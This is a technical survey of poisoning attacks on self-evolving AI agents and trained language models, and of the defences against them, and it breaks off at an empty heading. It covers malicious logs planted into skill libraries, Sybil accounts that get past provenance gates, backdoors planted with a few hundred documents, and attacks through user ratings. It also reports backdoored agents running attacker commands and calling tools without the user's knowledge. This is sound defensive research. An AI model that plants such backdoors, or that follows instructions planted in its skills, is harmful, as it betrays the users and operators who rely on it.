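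Luo and colleagues tested attacks on Trace2Skill and on SkillOpt, which revises a skill repeatedly and keeps the revisions that score best. With GPT-5.5, attacks using 20 malicious logs out of 40 succeeded about 70% of the time on both systems. The study didn't include SkillClaw, but its results suggest that agents often follow a planted instruction once it is in a skill, a question Chen and colleagues left open.

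Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, published in October, used only logs of correctly solved tasks. The danger comes from the evolver turning a habit that was right in those tasks into a rule for cases where it is wrong. The table gives the attack's success rate on Trace2Skill for three kinds of task:

| Logs chosen by the attacker | Logical inference | Recognising paraphrases | Writing code |
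|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34.0% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 60.0% | 73.5% | 14.3% |
| 15 | 71.1% | 95.7% | 36.6% |

The best figure, 95.7%, is far from typical. The attacker also seems to have chosen every log the system used to build the skill, so no honest logs diluted the attack. We therefore can't use these budgets to work out what share of malicious users a system can tolerate. They do show that an attack can need many more than three logs when each one has to be a correct solution.

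Zhang and colleagues also tried PoisonedEvolution in nine cases on Trace2Skill and nine on another system, AutoSkill. It never planted a complete behaviour, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases. If the true success rate were 61.5%, nine failures in a row would happen about once in 5,000 tries, so the two studies must have tested something different. At the 19% success rate for a behaviour as hard to plant as turning off safety checks, nine failures would happen about 15% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the same attack succeeded 93.6% of the time on paraphrases and 10.7% on code. Its success evidently varies too much with the task, the behaviour and the model for a single percentage to describe it.

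### Better evidence from the same people

Several designs are stricter about which logs may change a skill. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) divides each log into subtasks and judges whether a success came from the skill, the agent's own exploration or the environment. Only successful subtasks with a reusable discovery can change the library. This rule should exclude the failed logs in the attack on Trace2Skill. It might not exclude the logs used against SkillClaw, which recorded successes, or those in SkillPoison, which were all correct.

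SkillsVote then merges the subtasks that support the same change so that "repeated observations strengthen one change". Each vote comes from a piece of evidence rather than a person. Liu and colleagues measured the system's performance on coding tasks, where it did better than an agent without skills, so its resistance to attackers is unknown.

A commercial service from the company Zep checks success more thoroughly. According to *Learning by Doing* (Chalef, Evans and colleagues, 2026), it doesn't treat an agent's own report as proof that a task succeeded. A registered tool, an authorised person or an outside system can supply stronger verification. The service counts a task and all its retries as one piece of support, so nobody can make a lesson look common by repeating one task. But a user who completes three different tasks still supplies three pieces. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge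 that the service confirms who verified a result, not whether the result is true.

*AECG* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) limits the effect of repetition in another way. When it turns a stored procedure into a skill, it counts only that procedure's own track record as initial evidence, not the records of similar procedures. AECG is meant to keep unreliable skills out of use, but this rule would also make near-copies less useful to an attacker.

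Warning the agent when it uses a skill is a weaker defence. *EvoSkill Injection* (2026) tested two sets of instructions telling agents to verify skills and resolve conflicts between them. Harmful responses became less common, but the agents refused more requests, and malicious skills still entered the library.

### Counting independent users

Chen and colleagues propose a provenance-diversity gate, which checks where a lesson's support came from before the evolver can adopt the lesson. A lesson needs supporting logs from at least three users in three clusters, which are groups of accounts or logs that appear to be related. The gate also rejects a lesson if one source supplies most of the support, and penalises logs with very similar wording.

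In a pilot with three malicious logs in 30, all from one cluster, the gate cut the attack's success from 25 of 25 trials to 0 of 25. It also accepted a legitimate lesson supported by five varied sessions. But the attackers made no attempt to look independent, and one legitimate lesson is too little evidence to estimate how often the gate would reject others. The pilot also assumed that the logs supporting each lesson had already been identified. In practice, a model would have to identify them and could make mistakes.

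An attacker who knows the rule can open three Sybil accounts that look unrelated and submit one differently worded log from each. No account then supplies more than a third of the support. At the invented prices used earlier, this costs $3 with throwaway accounts or $150 with an identity check. The gate raises the number of accounts he needs from one to three, but that is still only 0.03% of 10,000 users, and the share shrinks as the service grows. The extra expense depends on how well the system recognises accounts with a common owner.

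Honest users with rare needs may find the gate harder to pass than an attacker does. Suppose the 100 users behind the unusual firewall write 1% of the logs on deployments, and the evolver reads 30 randomly chosen logs at a time. Only about one batch in 300 would include logs from three or more of these users. With 100 logs per batch, about 8% of batches would. An attacker who can send his three logs on the same day doesn't have to rely on chance to bring them together.

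The operator can reduce this disadvantage by tallying support across batches. The table shows the effect of requiring more users at the gate. It assumes that logs arrive at random from all 10,000 users and that every log from a firewall user supports the lesson.

| Users required | Share of all users | Attacker's cost at $50 per account | Average number of logs before the firewall lesson passes |
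|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03% | $150 | 300 |
| 10 | 0.1% | $500 | 1,050 |
| 30 | 0.3% | $1,500 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 1% | $5,000 | 52,000 |

Raising the threshold from three users to ten seems worthwhile for this group, though it means waiting for about 750 more logs. Requiring 100 would mean waiting until everyone in the group had contributed, which takes more than half as many logs as the whole pool contains. It makes sense to set a low threshold for lessons that can do little damage, such as using a longer timeout, and a much higher one for lessons that involve deleting files or changing where software comes from.

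Splitting the users among 100 evolvers and taking a vote, as described earlier, would give a proven tolerance that the gate lacks. But each group would then have, on average, only one of the 100 firewall users, and a single log is often too little for an evolver to act on, so the firewall lesson would probably lose the vote.

The gate also can't stop poison that arrives through honest users. If a malicious web page reaches 500 of them, their logs come from 500 real people with different tasks and writing styles, so the false lesson appears to have independent support even though every log got it from the same page. To catch this, the system would have to record where each claim in a log came from as well as whose log it was.

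Such records would also help after an attack, because if an operator only bans three Sybil accounts and deletes their logs, the sentence those logs added to the skill remains. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing each version of a skill back to its sources, and *SkillJack* (2026) argues for revoking everything derived from a record that turns out to be malicious.

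## Training the model on what users contribute

An operator can read a poisoned skill file and delete the bad sentence, but training spreads users' contributions across millions or billions of weights, which are harder to inspect.

Users' contributions can change the model's weights in two ways. In federated learning, each user's device trains a copy of the model on that user's data and sends the operator only the resulting change to the weights, called an update. The operator combines the updates, sends out the new model and repeats the process. In central training, the operator collects logs and ratings and trains the model itself, as Cursor does.

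Theorems about federated learning often show that training can tolerate almost half the contributors being Byzantine, meaning that they can send any numbers as updates. But in experiments on central training, a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough for an attack to succeed, however much clean data there is. Malicious users should be weaker attackers in central training, because they can only supply data.

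### Combining users' updates

The usual way to combine updates is to average them. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single Byzantine contributor can then choose the result. If the other 9,999 of 10,000 updates add up to s, that contributor can make the average equal t by sending 10,000t − s. The same method works against any average with fixed weights, so the breakdown point is 1/10,000, as it is for a mean of plain numbers.

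An alternative is to take the median or trimmed mean of the proposed changes to each weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, tested both on handwritten digits, with the training data split among 40 machines. Two of the machines (5%) trained on reversed labels, with each 0 marked as a 9, each 1 as an 8 and so on. With averaging, these two machines lowered a simple classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 76.8%. Accuracy was 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

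Yin and colleagues also proved how many Byzantine contributors each rule tolerates. The trimmed mean has to discard at least the Byzantine share from each end, and that share must be below one half. For the median, the condition is roughly

a/U + √(d ln(Ub)/U) + 0.47S/√b < 1/2

where d is the number of weights, b is the number of records per user, and S, which is at least 1, measures how lopsided honest updates are. With 10,000 users and ten records each, this fails for any model with more than about 100 weights, even if nobody is malicious. The median may still work on larger models. It did in the digits experiment, where the classifier had about 7,850 weights and there were only 40 machines. But the theorem doesn't explain why.

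Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one contributor's whole update. It picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the U − f − 2 other updates closest to it, where f is the number of Byzantine contributors the operator wants to tolerate. Krum requires 2f + 2 < U, which allows up to 4,998 Byzantine contributors out of 10,000. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) describes a small change that raises this to 4,999.

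Krum's proof also requires honest updates to be very accurate. With f = 100, the typical error in an honest update must be less than 1/200 of the length of the ideal update. A user with ten records is very unlikely to produce an update that accurate.

Even below these limits, attackers can push the model in the wrong direction. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with three honest contributors, who propose −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers, who propose −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which is within the range of honest values, as the breakdown point guarantees, but has the opposite sign to the honest average of 0.1.

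### How far attackers can move the result

A more informative measure than the breakdown point is (f, κ)-robustness, which comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023). Take any U updates and treat any U − f of them as the honest ones. Let x̄ be the average of those honest updates and V their variance, meaning their mean squared distance from x̄. A rule with result R is (f, κ)-robust if it always satisfies

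‖R − x̄‖² ≤ κV

The inequality has to hold for every choice of U − f updates because the operator doesn't know who is honest. If κ is 4, attackers can move the result by at most two standard deviations of the honest updates.

The table shows the κ that researchers have proved for each rule with 10,000 contributors. It uses formulas collected by Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*.

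| Byzantine contributors (f) | Trimmed mean | Median | Krum | Lower limit for any rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| 4,000 | 36 | 36 | 18 | 2 |
| 4,900 | 3,749 | 2,601 | 153 | 24.5 |

All three rules tolerate 4,900 attackers in the sense that the error is finite, but the trimmed mean's guarantee then allows an error of 61 standard deviations, which is too large to be useful in practice. When there are few attackers, the trimmed mean has by far the best guarantee.

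### Differences that no rule can remove

The lower limit in the last column comes from differences among honest users. Suppose 9,000 users propose 0 for some weight, 1,000 propose 1, and the operator wants to tolerate 1,000 attackers. If the 1,000 who propose 1 are the attackers, all the honest users agree, so V is zero and the rule must return exactly 0.

The attackers could instead be 1,000 of the people who propose 0. The honest average is then 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. The rule receives the same numbers as before, so it still returns 0 and is wrong by about 0.11. The squared error is 0.125 times the honest variance, which is the limit in the table.

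Chen and colleagues proved that this error can persist no matter how long training continues. In the worst case, the average squared slope of the honest users' error, which would be zero at the best possible model, stays at or above G²f/(U − a − f). Here a is the actual number of attackers and G² measures how much honest users' ideal updates differ.

### Guessing the number of attackers

A trimmed mean or Krum needs a value for f before training starts, but nobody knows a. Chen and colleagues showed that if f is smaller than a, the error can be arbitrarily large. If f is at least a, the lowest κ any rule can guarantee is f/(U − a − f), and they found a rule that comes within a factor of 84 of this minimum. With 100 attackers among 10,000 users, the minimum is 0.010 if the operator prepares for 100 attackers and 0.68 if the operator prepares for 4,000.

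They also measured the effect with a trimmed mean and 16 simulated users training a ten-category image classifier. The attackers sent random noise. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent for users with similar data and with very different data.

| Attackers assumed | None present, similar data | None present, different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, different data |
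|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

Assuming three attackers when there were four was disastrous. Assuming seven lowered the score by only about two points when users had similar data, but by 11 when their data were very different. With very different data, a rule set for four attackers scored higher when they were present (54.6%) than when they were absent (48.5%), probably because it trimmed the attackers' noise when they were present and honest users' unusual updates when they were not.

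An operator whose users are similar should therefore err toward overestimating the number of malicious contributors, but when users are varied, overestimating can do as much damage as some attacks.

Newer rules do better but don't remove the problem. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) tested a rule that learns how much weight to give each user, using 200 simulated users with uneven data, 40% of them malicious. When the attackers mislabelled their images, the new rule reached 70.5% accuracy on photographs, compared with 62.2% for the best existing rule. On digits, a rule based on the geometric median lost more than 31% of its accuracy under a combined attack as users' data became more uneven. One part of the paper's error bound shrinks as each user computes updates from more records, but other parts depend on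 differences among honest users and do not shrink.

An operator with some trusted data can depend less on an honest majority. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, keep a small vetted dataset on the server to compute a reference update. The system then pulls each user's update towards the reference, more strongly if the two point in different directions. They prove that training still converges under a weaker assumption than usual about the malicious share. The vetted data have to represent all the users, as do the trusted records that can be used to pick one answer from a list.

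### A few hundred poisoned documents

Research on central training has mostly studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

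Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they resumed training an existing model and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, which is closer to what an agent's operator does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data meant to make it comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little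 effect on the attack. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results.

When Souly and colleagues stopped adding poison and continued training the model on clean data, the backdoor attack's success fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. The speed of the decline differed between three ways of mixing in the poison, although all three had worked almost perfectly at first. Three cases are too few to explain the difference. The study didn't test whether a backdoor from the original training would survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

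Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent run the attacker's command when a certain kind of file path appeared. The attack succeeded in at least one of 32 attempts on 13.1% of prompts for the model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% for 1.7 billion and 92.7% for 4 billion. A single attempt is less reliable, and the 92.7% figure is compatible with a success rate as low as 8% per attempt.

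The largest model still ran the command sometimes when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so their results show that larger models are easier to poison, not that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

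### How constant the number is

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-weight model. The poisoned examples were meant to plant a backdoor that made an agent call a tool without the user's knowledge. The backdoor never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they were 49% of the data, and working backdoors became common from about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the Llama experiment, which increased it a hundredfold.

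*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that far fewer examples were enough to backdoor an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. The backdoor worked about half the time with 19 poisoned examples, or 3.5% of the data. The number needed can therefore stay roughly constant as clean data grow and still differ fiftyfold between tasks, so an operator can't treat 250 as a safe limit.

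Clean data sometimes help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) tested whether poisoned examples could make models answer in German when a prompt contained a certain name. One model answered in German 0% of the time after training on the poisoned examples alone, and 98.7% of the time after training on the same examples with a large amount of clean data. In another test, with 30,000 examples in total, the rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned and fell to 0% when all were. A developer who tests suspicious data separately from clean data could therefore wrongly conclude that the suspicious data are harmless.

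This contradicts the simple rule that only the number of poisoned examples matters, but it gives operators no reason to expect honest users to dilute an attack.

### Average error and rare triggers

The two lines of research give different tolerances mainly because they measure different kinds of damage. The robust combining rules above limit how far attackers can push the average update, and their theorems concern overall performance. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave backdoors out of their analysis.

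A backdoor, like any attack on a narrow set of queries, barely affects overall performance. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models scored 58.5% on standard tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

Small amounts of poison may do very little average damage. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) proved that a small poisoned share ε typically raises a model's average error in proportion to ε², provided that the error depends smoothly on the model's weights and training has reached the best fit to clean data. This is because a small shift in the weights barely changes the error at the best fit. Under these conditions, cutting the poisoned share from 10% to 0.1% would reduce the damage by a factor of 10,000. In the language models they trained, the damage followed other powers of ε, which changed with model size and training time. Their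 experiments used random corruption, so the results don't show how much poison a backdoor needs.

Robust combining rules can also let a backdoor through. Suppose honest proposals for each weight form a bell curve, and 1% of contributors push every median in the direction they want. Each median moves by about 0.013 standard deviations, roughly equal to its ordinary sampling error with 10,000 users, so no single weight looks wrong. But the attackers' shifts add up across weights, while random sampling errors mostly cancel out. Across a million independent weights, the attackers' combined shift is about 1,000 times the sampling error in the same direction.

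That factor is the square root of the number of weights. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that the worst-case error of medians or trimmed means taken weight by weight is larger than that of the best known rules by the same factor, assuming only that honest updates have limited variance in every direction. Better rules avoid this factor but still allow some shift, and a small shift may be enough for a backdoor.

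Poisoned data is even harder for these rules to handle when it arrives through honest users, because every update comes from a genuine contributor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* cites a 2026 experiment in which attackers poisoned less than 10% of the data in federated training and spread the poisoned data across honest users. The backdoor worked more than 85% of the time, and defences designed for malicious contributors missed it.

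### Upvotes and downvotes

Many companies also train their models on users' ratings. A user who can only rate answers has less control than one who can write training examples, because the model writes the text. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a user could still change what the model told everyone. The attacker got the model to produce a false claim some of the time, then upvoted that claim and downvoted the true answer.

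In the main experiments, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement, without the attacker's prompt. The model chose a false statement about an invented animal 5% of the time before the attack and 65% after it. For a fake financial headline, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

Again, the number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 malicious ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the fake headline 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ratings on other subjects neither help nor oppose them. Unrelated records do little to protect a query in a case library for the same reason.

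The attack was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. The claims about the animal and the headline didn't appear even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000. With 5,000 out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant, and appeared in 60% of the model's solutions after 200 malicious ratings. The model could already write such code, so the ratings only had to make it more likely. The researchers report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions with DPO, a training method that compares pairs of answers.

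Attackers can do much less with ratings alone than with direct access to the training data. When the researchers put 200 false examples directly into the training data, the model repeated the false claims in 93% of open-ended answers. The models were also small and hadn't gone through the checks a company would run before release, so the results don't show that the same ratings would change a commercial product.

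If many honest users rate the same pair of answers, the tolerance is easier to calculate. Suppose 70% of them prefer answer A and attackers always choose B. The attackers need 28.6% of the ratings on that pair to force a tie. If only 51% of honest users prefer A, the attackers need 2%.

The next table converts the counts from the experiments into numbers of accounts. It assumes that each account supplies ten examples or ratings and that the same counts apply to the pool of 100,000 records.

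| Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Accounts | Share of 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in an adapter, about half the time | 19 | 2 | 0.02% |
| Choosing a fake headline | 100 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 25 | 0.25% |
| Hidden tool call | 1,000 | 100 | 1% |

The first row is the least certain because that experiment had only about 540 training examples. If the counts stayed the same while the service grew to a million users, every share in the last column would be 100 times smaller.

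### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

An operator can also limit how much each user can affect the model, without identifying the malicious ones. User-level differential privacy does this by adding randomness to training. It is usually used to keep people from learning about a user by studying the model, but a user whose data barely affect the model also can't do it much harm.

Training is λ-differentially private at the user level if replacing everything one user contributed multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^λ. (Most texts write ε instead of λ.) These outcomes include the agent behaving in a particular way on a particular query, so the guarantee covers backdoors as well as general damage.

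Replacing a users one after another multiplies the probability by at most e^(aλ). If the agent would show the attacker's behaviour with probability p₀ without an attack, raising this to p takes at least

a ≥ ln(p/p₀)/λ

malicious users. The probabilities here include the randomness of training itself. For p = 50%, the minimum numbers are:

| Probability without an attack | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
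|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 17 | 161 |
| 0.1% | 7 | 63 | 622 |
| 0.001% | 11 | 109 | 1,082 |

With 10,000 users and λ = 0.1, the agent provably tolerates 108 colluding users, or 1.08%, for a behaviour it would otherwise show once in 100,000 times. The protection weakens exponentially as more attackers join. Ten attackers can multiply the behaviour's probability by at most 2.7, 50 by 148, and 100 by about 22,000.

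The drawback is that the added noise makes the result less accurate. Suppose the operator averages 10,000 users' timeouts, each limited to between 0 and 3,600 seconds. One user can move the average by up to 0.36 seconds, and a standard method adds random noise with an average size of 0.36/λ seconds. This is 3.6 seconds at λ = 0.1 and 36 seconds at λ = 0.01. The operator might accept 3.6 seconds of noise but probably not 36.

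Training a whole model requires far more noise, because each user can affect every weight. The operator shortens any update that exceeds a fixed length, then averages the updates and adds noise to every weight. The usual method allows a small probability δ that the guarantee fails. With a million weights, 10,000 users, λ = 0.1 and δ of one in a million, the total noise in one round is about ten times the maximum length of the average update, so the model would learn almost nothing. With ten million users, the noise would be about 1% of that length. Allowing for δ also lowers the 109 in the table to 102.

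The guarantee limits honest groups just as much. At λ = 0.01, the 100 firewall users can multiply the probability of the answer they need by at most 2.7. If the agent would otherwise give that answer 1% of the time, they can't raise it above 2.7%, however many records they contribute.

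## Tolerance over many rounds of updating

The tolerances given so far mostly describe an agent that learns once, but real agents keep learning. SkillClaw updates its skills every night, and Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours. Each round is another chance for an attack to succeed, and one that succeeds can affect all later rounds.

### A safe pool can produce an unsafe round

Suppose 1% of the 10,000 users are malicious, all their logs are malicious, and the evolver reads 30 randomly chosen logs each night. Suppose also that two malicious logs in a batch are enough to poison a skill, as they usually were in the PoisonedEvolution experiments. The average batch contains only 0.3 malicious logs, so the agent looks safe if judged by the average alone.

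If a share q of the logs is malicious, the chance that a batch of n contains exactly i of them is

P(i) = C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i logs from n. With n = 30 and q = 1%, the chance of drawing no malicious logs is 74.0% and the chance of drawing one is 22.4%. That leaves 3.6% for two or more. If each round is unsafe with probability P, the chance of at least one unsafe round in W independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)ᵂ, which is about 97% for 100 rounds. On average, the first unsafe batch arrives after 28 nights.

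| Logs in the batch | Malicious logs needed | Chance in one round | Chance in 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 3.6% | 97% |
| 30 | 3 | 0.33% | 28% |
| 30 | 4 | 0.02% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 2 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3 | 7.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 7 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

Raising the number of malicious logs an attack needs helps a lot. Larger batches help only if that number rises with batch size. Seven logs in 100 is about the same share as two in 30, but the malicious share of a random batch of 100 rarely strays that far from the 1% average. If two malicious logs are still enough in a batch of 100, about a quarter of all rounds are unsafe.

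The number of malicious users the agent can tolerate also falls as it keeps running. If an attack needs two logs in 30, keeping the total risk below 5% allows at most 10 malicious users in 10,000 over 100 rounds, and three over 1,000 rounds. In general, if an attack needs t logs, the tolerable share of malicious users over W rounds is roughly proportional to W^(−1/t).

### Attackers who choose their moment

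Federated learning has the same problem when only some users' devices are online. Maric and Abbas (2026), in *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning*, replace the usual condition on the whole population with one for each round:

f(t)/n(t) < τ

Here n(t) is the number of participants in round t, f(t) is how many of them are malicious, and τ is the share that the aggregation rule tolerates. A violation is called "exposure" rather than "failure" because the attack may still be too weak to do damage. Some rules, such as Krum, also need a minimum number of participants, so a round can be unsafe simply because too few took part.

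A round with fewer participants is sometimes safer. If τ is one half and 1% of users are malicious, a round with one participant is unsafe 1% of the time. With two participants this rises to 2%, because one attacker is already half the group, but with three it falls to 0.03%.

These figures assume that attackers take part as often as everyone else. If honest users each join 1% of rounds and the 100 attackers join every round, an average round has 99 honest participants and 100 malicious ones. An evolver that reads each day's logs has a similar weakness, because the attackers can all submit their logs on the same day. Drawing logs at random from the whole pool would remove this advantage, but the agent would learn about new problems more slowly.

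Maric and Abbas suggest postponing an update until enough users have taken part, and capping the weight of accounts that participate unusually often.

### How large a sample is enough

A large enough random sample can make every round safe with high probability. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved that the malicious share stays within τ in all W rounds with probability at least p if the sample size n satisfies

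n ≥ ln(W/(1 − p)) / D(τ, q)

D(τ, q) = τ ln(τ/q) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − q))

The quantity D measures how unlikely a malicious share of τ is in a sample when the true share is q. With q = 1% and 99% confidence, a rule that tolerates 10% malicious participants needs a sample of at least 64 for 100 rounds and 96 for 10,000 rounds. A rule that tolerates 5% needs at least 224 for 100 rounds. With the same q, a server that follows one randomly chosen user per round has a 37% chance of avoiding the attackers for 100 rounds.

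The problem is harder without a central server, because every participant draws a separate sample. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) proposes a system in which each participant fetches the models of s randomly chosen others in every round and combines them with its own. Let b̂ be a number such that, with high probability, no honest participant ever samples more than b̂ attackers in a round. The effective adversarial fraction is b̂/(s + 1), the largest malicious share that the system has to withstand among the s + 1 models a participant combines.

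In one experiment, 10 of 100 participants were malicious, and each participant sampled 15 others in each of 200 rounds. The effective fraction of malicious participants was 7/16, or 44%, more than four times the true share. Any more attackers would have pushed it above one half.

El Mrini and colleagues also proved that, with H honest participants, a sufficient sample size is

s ≥ max{1/(1/2 − q)², 3/q} × ln(4WH/(1 − p)) + 2

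with the first term rounded up. The sample therefore has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of participants. But for 10,000 participants, 1% of them malicious, the formula requires 5,942 peers each over 100 rounds at 99% confidence. A direct binomial calculation shows that eight are enough for an honest majority. Part of the gap arises because the formula keeps the effective fraction within a constant multiple of the true one, which is a stronger guarantee. The researchers themselves recommend calculating the distribution directly. In their simulations with 100,000 participants, 10% of them malicious, samples of 30 kept an honest majority for everyone through 200 rounds.

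### Small shifts that add up

An attacker can also do damage without ever winning a round. Suppose a training system averages 100 users' proposed changes to one weight in every round. Honest proposals have a standard deviation of 1, and one attacker always proposes a change one standard deviation above the honest average. This shifts the result by about 0.01, a tenth of its random error, so no single round looks wrong. Over many rounds, the random errors partly cancel out while the attacker's shifts add up. After 100 rounds the total shift is as large as the total random error, and after 10,000 it is ten times as large.

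Training usually pulls a model back towards a good fit, so the damage may level off instead of growing forever. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that it need not disappear, however. If a rule ignores who sent what in earlier rounds, the remaining error can be at least of order

εσ²/μ

where ε is the malicious share of contributors, σ² is the variance of honest updates, and μ measures how strongly training pulls the model back. This applies to the median, the trimmed mean and Krum, as all three treat each round separately.

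Their solution is for each contributor to send a running average of their updates, called momentum:

mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

Here gₜ is the contributor's new update and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight past updates get. Averaging each contributor's proposals in the example over 100 rounds reduces the standard deviation among honest users from 1 to 0.1. The attacker is still one unit above the honest average, which is now ten standard deviations. For the same reason, a batch of records from one user reveals more than a single record.

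Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the error then shrinks towards zero as training continues, in proportion to √((1/U + ε)/W). With 10,000 contributors and 1% of them malicious, reaching the same error takes roughly 100 times as many rounds as without attackers. The guarantee is more useful for showing this trend than for calculating a safe number of rounds. Their own combining rule shortens updates that are far from the previous result. For this rule, the guarantee covers at most 10% malicious contributors and includes a constant of 4,000. *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, a 2022 reply, showed that redesigned attacks could get around the rule.

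Averaging over time also requires contributors to keep the same identities from round to round. If different contributors can be malicious in every round, no method can bring the error below the lower limit. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with identification, to stop attackers from returning under new names.

Even then, a large shared memory may collect too little data on each user. If each round draws 30 of 10,000 users, each user takes part about once every 333 rounds. With one round a night, collecting 100 contributions from each user would take about 91 years. Averaging over time therefore suits a small team or a few heavy users better than thousands of occasional ones. It also assumes that honest users' data come from the same distribution, so an honest user with unusual needs could look like a persistent attacker.

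The nearest equivalent in agent memory is a trust score for each writer, like the one in SuperLocalMemory. But a score based on suspicious records can miss a bias too small to notice in any single record. According to Bhardwaj, the hardest attack to detect comes from an agent that behaves well for a long time before it starts writing false records. An average over a long period reacts slowly to such a change, while an average over a short period is worse at catching a small, steady bias.

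### Poison that honest users pass on

Contamination can grow even if no attacker contributes again. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that agents tend to produce answers similar to the ones they retrieve for similar tasks. If a retrieved answer is wrong, the agent often repeats the error and stores it as a new record.

In one test without attackers, an agent answering questions about hospital records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed memory of 100 correct examples. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when the agent stored every answer it gave, and rose to 38.9% when it stored only correct answers. In a more extreme case, *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes a memory in which 99% of the records became false, even though the agent itself wrote every false record added after the start, in good faith.

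A simple recurrence shows when this kind of growth takes off. Let εₜ be the poisoned share of records in round t, in a pool of constant size. Each poisoned record leads honest users' sessions to replace an average of c clean records with poisoned ones per round when nearly all the pool is clean, and fewer as clean records run out. The system removes a share r of the poisoned records per round and replaces them with clean ones. Then

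εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + cεₜ(1 − εₜ) − rεₜ

If c is greater than r, a small contamination grows until it settles at 1 − r/c. If c is smaller than r, it dies out. The next table illustrates this with invented rates, starting from 1% poisoned records and assuming c = 10%.

| Poisoned records removed per round | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 14% | 52% | 60% |
| 8% | 2.5% | 5.5% | 20% |
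| 12% | 0.35% | 0.13% | 0% |

Copying raises contamination even when removal is faster. Suppose that each round, the system removes 12% of the poison and attackers add new poison equal to 0.1% of the pool. Without copying, contamination would settle at 0.8%. With c = 10%, it would settle at about 4%, five times as high.

Real copying rates probably depend on the model, the task and how the system links its records. In one case that Yang and colleagues traced, the search results contained no poisoned record, but a harmless fact among them was linked to one. The memory system followed the link and gave the agent both.

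### How fast bad behaviour spreads

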